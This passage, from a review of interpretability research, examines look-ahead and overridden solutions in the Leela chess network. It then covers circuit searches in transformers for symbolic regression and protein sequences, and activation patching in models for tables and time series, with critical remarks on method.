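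Look-ahead still seems to occur in these unsolved puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, patching and ablation gave similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Look-ahead may not have produced every forgotten solution. The intermediate outputs play weakly, with a rating of about 1,080 after layer 10 compared with 2,270 for the full network. Early layers also tend to favour captures, and most of the forgotten solutions are captures, so a layer could output the right move only because it is a capture.

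A stricter test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Removing the single connection in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers removed the head's other connections. Removing the corresponding connection in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, since the information may also take other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributed to a substantial share of the solutions, but its role in the rest is less certain.

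In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still led after the last layer's attention heads, which leaves only the final MLP to displace it. To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used measures such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a measure c, weighted by the probability π of each move m:

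preference = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

If one move has a probability of 0.6 and raises king safety by 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.4 and lowers it by 0.25, the preference weighted by probability is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The preference for moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats grew across the late layers.

The researchers then added a vector to the residual stream after layer 13 that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, while random vectors helped much less. This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. However, the vector also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. It seems to make Leela play more aggressively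 in general, which helps in puzzles where sacrifices often win. The 71.7% therefore doesn't measure how often a preference for safety caused the original error.

That preference may well be useful in ordinary games. The last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, even though it overrides some correct solutions. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained another Leela network on puzzles alone, which made it better at puzzles but lowered its playing rating by about 260 points. Before this training, the network ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. This is consistent with the solution being narrowly overridden, but it doesn't show that an earlier layer had preferred the right move.

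### What a full circuit would need

The evidence for representation and use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that look-ahead decides the output. Even for use, the studies identify important squares and some heads that connect them, but not how the network finds the rook move to h4, evaluates it, or uses the result to raise the logit for the knight move. The MLPs are largely unexplained. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the heads they found could solve the puzzles with the rest of the network ablated, so there is no faithfulness score comparable to those for language circuits.

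A more complete account would have to follow information through both attention and MLPs. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted this for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained sparse approximations of every attention layer and MLP. These approximations have features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and the researchers measured how switching off one feature affects later features and the chosen move.

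In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off one feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low initial probability to features that overvalue defence, much like the preference for safety in forgotten puzzles. In another position, they found signs of look-ahead and identified more of the intermediate steps than the earlier studies had. But each of these pathways explains only one move in a single position, and many of the features still have no clear interpretation.

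## Equations, tables and protein sequences

Unlike in the chess studies, researchers have extracted circuits from transformers that find equations for numerical data and from transformers that read protein sequences, and tested those circuits on their own. In transformers for tables and time series, they have so far patched or removed individual parts of the model.

### Finding an equation for a set of points

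Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Given enough points (x₁, x₂, y) with y = x₁ + sin(x₂), a program should return that formula. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (February 2026) study NeSymReS, a transformer that does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the points into vectors, and the decoder uses them to write the formula one token at a time, with each operator before its arguments, from a vocabulary of only about 20 tokens. NeSymReS recovered 61.3% of 10,000 formulas without numerical constants. The researchers left out formulas with constants because a separate program has to fit the constants afterwards.

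They searched for the part of the encoder that leads the decoder to write a particular operator, such as sine. For each operator, they chose 500 formulas that contained it and that the model could recover, and used 100 for the search and 400 for testing. The sine formulas contained no cosine, so that the two could not be confused. The encoder has about 117 components, counting attention heads and MLPs.

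Good counterfactuals are hard to write for this model because its encoder sees only numbers. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the formula above gives y = 1.91. With an exponential in place of the sine, y is 8.39. Changing one operator therefore changes y at nearly every point. Van Breda and Acar compared three replacement values for an activation:

- **Mean:** its average over 1,000 equations from the training data.
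- **Resampled:** its average over versions of the same formula in which other, unrelated operators replace the target.
- **Single substitute:** its value when the most closely related operator replaces the target, such as cosine for sine.

### PATCHES: evolving a circuit

PATCHES searches for a circuit by sampling many candidates and gradually improving them. Each candidate gives every component a number between 0 and 1, and the search patches out all components with a number above 0.5. After scoring 40 candidates, it shifts the distribution it samples from towards the best ones. This evolution strategy, called CMA-ES, also learns which components' numbers tend to vary together in good candidates. After 250 generations, it has tried 10,000 candidates. The score to minimise is

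F(C) = |C| + 100 × Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C))

|C| is the number of components in the circuit, Sᵢ(C) is its result on performance measure i, and Tᵢ is the required result. Falling short by 0.01 costs as much as adding one component. For example, a circuit of 57 components that meets every requirement scores 57. It beats a circuit of 50 components that falls 0.10 short on one measure, which scores 50 + 10 = 60.

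Each PATCHES candidate changes many components at once, so the result doesn't depend on the order of testing, unlike in ACDC. PATCHES found smaller circuits than a step-by-step search in 22 of 24 comparisons. For addition, one of its circuits had 57 components, compared with 87 for the step-by-step search. The step-by-step search stops when it can't remove any single component, but a circuit that passes this test may still be much larger than the smallest possible one.

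Van Breda and Acar measured performance either by accuracy (how often the right operator ranks first, in the top two or in the top three) or by a normalised logit score. A circuit had to perform within 10 percentage points of the full model, patching it out had to reduce performance to below 25%, and removing any one component had to cause a clear drop. Of 28 circuits for eight operators, 13 met all three criteria.

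The sine circuit found with mean patching and accuracy scores is one of the 13. These are its results on the 400 test formulas:

| Measure | Full model | Whole encoder patched | Only the 57-component circuit intact | Circuit patched out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine ranks first | 73% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sine in top two | 83% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Sine in top three | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Normalised logit score | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

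The circuit nearly matches the model on accuracy, but its logit score is 0.19 lower, so it would have failed the logit version of the test.

### Are mean patches and accuracy scores better?

Van Breda and Acar recommend mean patching, and their results seem to support it. Of the circuits found with mean patches, 11 of 12 met all three criteria, compared with 2 of 12 for resampled patches and none of the four for single substitutes. But many of the failures occurred because the replacement values didn't remove the operator, and no circuit can pass the second criterion in those cases. Even with the whole encoder patched, addition stayed in the top three 99% of the time with resampled patches, and sine stayed there 70% of the time when cosine was the substitute.

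Mean patching worked well for the less common operators, but for the two most common, addition and multiplication, the search returned empty circuits, which the researchers left out of the 28. These two operators are so common in the training data that the model defaults to them, so a circuit with no components already met the requirements.

The case for accuracy scores is weaker, since they gave a smaller circuit than logit scores in only 7 of 12 matched comparisons. For sine with mean patches, the circuit chosen by logit score was smaller (52 components) and more accurate (it ranked sine first 79% of the time). The best argument for accuracy scores is that one logarithm circuit passed the logit test without ever ranking the logarithm first, which the full model did 31% of the time.

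The accuracy-based logarithm circuit ranked the logarithm first 66% of the time, over twice as often as the full model. The paper defines faithfulness using the absolute difference between circuit and model, so this circuit should have failed. It passed because in practice the test only penalizes circuits that do worse than the model. It would be safer to report both scores and to treat a large improvement as a departure from the model.

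A more serious concern is that every test formula contains the target operator, so a circuit that always predicted sine would look faithful when tested on sine formulas. The researchers also tested formulas where the full model had left the right operator out of its top three predictions, and some circuits recovered it in up to 23.2% of cases. They see this as a sign of specialisation, but a bias towards the operator would have the same effect. Testing the circuits on formulas without the operator would help distinguish specialisation from bias.

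### What a circuit of half the encoder explains

The 28 circuits contain between 40% and 78% of the encoder's components. They show which parts are enough under a particular kind of patching, but van Breda and Acar don't identify what any head computes, so we still don't know how the encoder recognises a sine wave in a set of points. Comparing the circuits' components doesn't help much either, because the circuits for sine, cosine and tangent were no more similar to one another than to those for addition, multiplication and powers. Overlap is also hard to interpret at this size, since two sets of 57 components chosen at random from the 117 would share about 28.

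The researchers also tried patching one component at a time, which they call direct logit attribution. (The term usually refers to multiplying a component's output by the matrix that produces the logits, which wouldn't work directly here because the encoder affects the logits only through the decoder.) They ranked the components by their separate effects, then restored them to a fully patched model in that order. For sine, performance didn't improve until they had restored about 50 components, and it reached the required level only after they had restored almost all of them. This fits Kadu and colleagues' warning that patching one component at a time generally misses interactions.

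Probes didn't help find the circuit either. Their accuracy at detecting whether a formula contained a sine was about 94% for components inside the circuit and 93% for components outside it.

### Repeated segments in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard ones as a letter. Evolution sometimes duplicates part of a chain, and mutations then gradually make the two copies differ. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use such repeats. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. If a hidden amino acid lies in a repeated segment, the model can copy the answer from the other repeat.

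ESM-3 predicted the hidden amino acid correctly 99.8% of the time in random sequences with an exact repeat, 99.0% in natural proteins with an exact repeat, and 79.0% in natural proteins whose copies differed in up to half of their amino acids. ESM-C did about equally well. When one copy had gained or lost amino acids, so that the two no longer lined up, both models were right less than half the time. The researchers left these cases out of the circuit analysis.

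For the counterfactual, they changed only the copy without the hidden amino acid, replacing each amino acid with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a standard table based on how often amino acids replace one another in evolution. For example, KLRHQ becomes RIKYE. The sequence keeps its length and much of its chemistry, but the two copies no longer match. In one of their examples, the hidden amino acid is valine (V) and the counterfactual has isoleucine (I) at the matching position, so a model that simply copied would answer I instead of V.

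Pomerants and colleagues compared likely substitutes with unlikely ones, and with shuffling or masking the copy. Likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, perhaps because they preserve more information for the rest of the network to use. But these small circuits remained about as faithful when the researchers tested them with the other counterfactuals. Likely substitutes therefore seem to help mainly by making the ranking of important components more accurate.

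### Exact and approximate repeats

To find circuits, Pomerants and colleagues estimated the importance of every head and MLP by attribution patching with integrated gradients. They then tested the highest-ranked components with real patches. Reaching 85% faithfulness required about 14% of ESM-3's components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. ESM-C needed about 25% in both cases.

In ESM-3, the circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components in the circuits for exact repeats. It handled exact repeats at least as well as those circuits did, but they didn't fully recover performance on approximate repeats. In ESM-C, the circuits were about the same size, and again only the one for approximate repeats transferred well to the other task. This makes it less likely that the ESM-3 circuit for approximate repeats transferred better just because it was larger and had more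 working components. The results are good evidence that the models use one core mechanism for both tasks and need something extra when the copies differ.

### How the models find the matching amino acid

The researchers then studied the heads that appeared in at least four of five searches for the approximate-repeat circuit. They grouped them by features such as attention patterns:

| Type of head | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
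|---|---|---|
| Attends a fixed distance away | 99 | 62 |
| Favours certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction | 7 | 12 |

The induction heads resemble those in language models, but they attend from one copy to the matching position in the other. The hidden position contains no amino acid to match, so information about its neighbours has to come first. The proposed mechanism has three stages:

1. In the early layers, fixed-distance heads gather information about neighbouring positions. MLP neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of similar ones, such as valine and isoleucine.
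2. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden position to its counterpart and copy the amino acid there. Neurons that are more active inside repeats often lower the probability of the right answer.
3. In the late layers, MLPs adjust the final probabilities. The last MLP in ESM-3 makes the model less confident in the right answer, while the one in ESM-C makes it more confident.

The evidence is strongest for the copying step. Induction heads were the first group whose outputs favoured the right answer in the logit lens analysis. Their connections to the output had an average estimated importance of 40.9, compared with 2.6 for fixed-distance heads.

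It is less certain how the induction heads find the right position. The estimates come from gradients, and the averages include only connections that help. The input embeddings had little direct effect on the induction heads in ESM-3, as expected if earlier components prepare the information, but they had a relatively strong effect in ESM-C. Path patching from the fixed-distance heads to the induction heads would test this more directly.

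Pomerants and colleagues used BLOSUM62 both to choose the counterfactuals and to label neurons with amino acid groups. Because this could be circular, they repeated the neuron search with shuffled copies of the table. They recovered 83% of the original neurons overall, and 73.5% of those they had matched to groups of similar amino acids, so most of the matched neurons don't depend on the choice of counterfactual. However, the neuron search is much less stable than the search for heads. In ESM-3, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any of the five runs appeared in at least four.

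The mechanism may also help explain the models' mistakes. ESM-3 got only 45% of approximate repeats right when the segments had ten or fewer amino acids and the copies differed in more than a quarter of them. It got 96% right at similar substitution rates when the segments had 26 or more. The researchers also gradually mutated one copy of exact repeats, leaving the matching amino acid unchanged. The estimated contribution of the induction heads fell sharply at 30% to 40% substitutions in segments of ten, but only at 75% to 80% in segments of 30. Longer segments presumably leave enough matching neighbours for the model to align the copies.

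### Predicting a number from a table

TabPFN-2.5 takes a whole table as input. Most rows have a known answer, and the model predicts the missing ones in a single pass, without further training. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (June 2026), Gupta, Kumar and colleagues patched the version that predicts numbers. In each of its 18 layers, one attention block moves information between rows and another moves it between features in the same row. They studied the between-feature block, which has three heads.

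The researchers used two synthetic tasks, y = ab + c and the square of the sum of 50 features, and scored each patch by its normalised effect on the predicted number. For the second task, adding 3 to each of ten features produced an average gap of −1.81 between the clean and corrupted predictions. Replacing 25 features with random values produced an average gap of only about −0.05, because some predictions rose while others fell. They rejected random replacement because dividing by such a small gap makes the scores unstable.

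On the first task, restoring a whole layer's state recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at every layer. Any patch of the whole residual stream gives this result by construction, so it doesn't show where the calculation happens, though Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that the information is widely distributed.

Patching individual heads is more informative. The table shows the layer, counting from 0, where each head had its largest effect. It gives the effects in standard deviations (σ) or as a percentage of the gap.

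| Task and head | Largest effect of patching | Largest effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| ab + c, head 0 | Layer 13 (0.228σ) | Layer 13 (0.015σ) |
| ab + c, head 1 | Layer 12 (0.196σ) | Layer 12 (0.016σ) |
| ab + c, head 2 | Layer 6 (0.228σ) | Layer 0 (0.076σ) |
| Squared sum, head 0 | Layer 5 (13.2%) | Layer 15 (0.023σ) |
| Squared sum, head 1 | Layer 17 (−25.5%) | Layer 17 (0.035σ) |
| Squared sum, head 2 | Layer 13 (−18.5%) | Layer 16 (0.074σ) |

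On the first task, head 2 matters most at layer 6 when patched but at layer 0 when ablated. The tests can disagree because patching reveals only information that differs between the clean and corrupted tables, while ablation also removes information they share. At layer 0, the head might do something that any table requires, such as distinguishing features from answers. Its attention pattern alone wouldn't show this, because head 0 in that layer is just as selective, yet ablating it has almost no effect.

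Head 2's ablation peak moves to layer 16 on the second task, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to the task's complexity. However, its effect at layer 0 is 0.066σ, nearly as large as the peak, so the move could be a small change in ranking. The negative scores mean that a clean activation pushed the prediction further from the clean answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest this happened because the activation no longer fitted the corrupted state around it.

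They also patched and ablated groups of features, but those results are harder to trust. In ab + c, removing the group labelled c changed the prediction by at most 1%, although c accounts for half of the variation in y. The labels may be wrong, because the model expands the three features into seven columns and puts those columns into groups of three, so a, b and c can't each have their own group.

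The researchers also looked for a general direction that represents multiplication. They averaged the difference between activations with b present and with b set to 0, then added this average to the activations for new samples. This had almost no effect on the model's error. The differences were large for individual samples but shrank about 300-fold when averaged, which suggests that the model represents the relationship differently in each context. Patching between matched inputs can still work then, because it doesn't require a direction that all samples share.

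These findings may not apply to newer models. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabPFN-3 represents each row with a single token, so it may have no direct counterpart to the heads that move information between features.

### Forecasting time series

Time-series transformers forecast quantities such as electricity use from past values. One of them, PatchTST, divides the past values into segments of several time steps and treats each segment as a token. The segments are called patches, but the name is unrelated to activation patching. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (November 2026) asked how much PatchTST relies on attention and how much on its MLPs.

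Kim and Kim made counterfactuals by shuffling 16-step chunks of the input. They then restored the clean output of the first attention layer or the first MLP and measured how much the forecast error fell. Restoring attention reduced the mean squared error by at most 0.022 on four datasets and by 0.036 to 0.229 on four others. Restoring the MLP helped more on seven of the eight, but the comparison favors the MLP because its clean output was computed from the clean attention output, so restoring it also restores some of what attention contributed. Kim and Kim therefore used the test only to show whether attention contributes at all.

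Setting attention to zero in the trained model raised the average error by 14.4%, but when Kim and Kim trained the model without attention from the start, its error was only 2.0% higher. The trained model therefore relies on attention, even though a model trained without it can do the task nearly as well. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) similarly found that replacing attention with a simple sum or a linear layer made no significant difference to forecasting performance.

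The result also depends on what a token represents. In iTransformer, each token holds the whole history of one variable, so attention compares variables rather than times. Ablating attention in this model did 1.32 times as much damage as ablating the MLPs, compared with 0.45 times in PatchTST. The two models differ in other ways, including how much of the past they take as input.

Studies of smaller units have had mixed results. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in the MLP of a one-layer PatchTST. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold changed forecasts on standardised data by only about 0.03 on average. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports that ablating any of 392 features in a large pretrained forecaster had an effect, and that the most important features were in the middle of the encoder. The paper describes these tests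 as statistically limited because they used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts. None of these studies produced a circuit comparable to those for equations or proteins.

### Why the circuits differ in size

The studies of equations, proteins and tables differ in several ways that could affect the size of a circuit:

| | Equations | Proteins | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | About 20 tokens | 20 amino acids | Any number |
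| Counterfactual | Average equation or different operator | Likely substitutes in one copy | Shifted feature values |
| Components searched | About 117 | About 1,200 in ESM-3 | Single heads and feature groups |
| Circuit size | 40–78% | 14–17% in ESM-3, about 25% in ESM-C | No circuit |

Van Breda and Acar think their circuits are large because the small vocabulary forces the model to spread complex syntax over many components. The protein results count against this explanation, since ESM-3 chooses from about as many tokens but needs a much smaller share of its components. But the tasks are very different, and copying an amino acid from a matching position is probably simpler than recognising an operator from numerical data.

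The counterfactuals may matter more. Changing one copy of a repeat leaves the rest of the protein intact, so components that process other parts of the sequence are less likely to behave differently. Changing the operator in a formula alters nearly all the y values, even when the two formulas differ by a single token, so most of the encoder may behave differently, including parts with no special role in recognising the operator.

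The apparent size of a circuit also depends on the size of its units. The ESM-3 circuit leaves out most heads but keeps nearly every MLP. When Pomerants and colleagues searched inside those MLPs, they found that about 3% of the neurons were enough to preserve most of the circuit's faithfulness. Van Breda and Acar kept or removed each MLP as a whole, so a search over neurons could show whether the equation circuits are really that large or whether most of each MLP is unnecessary.
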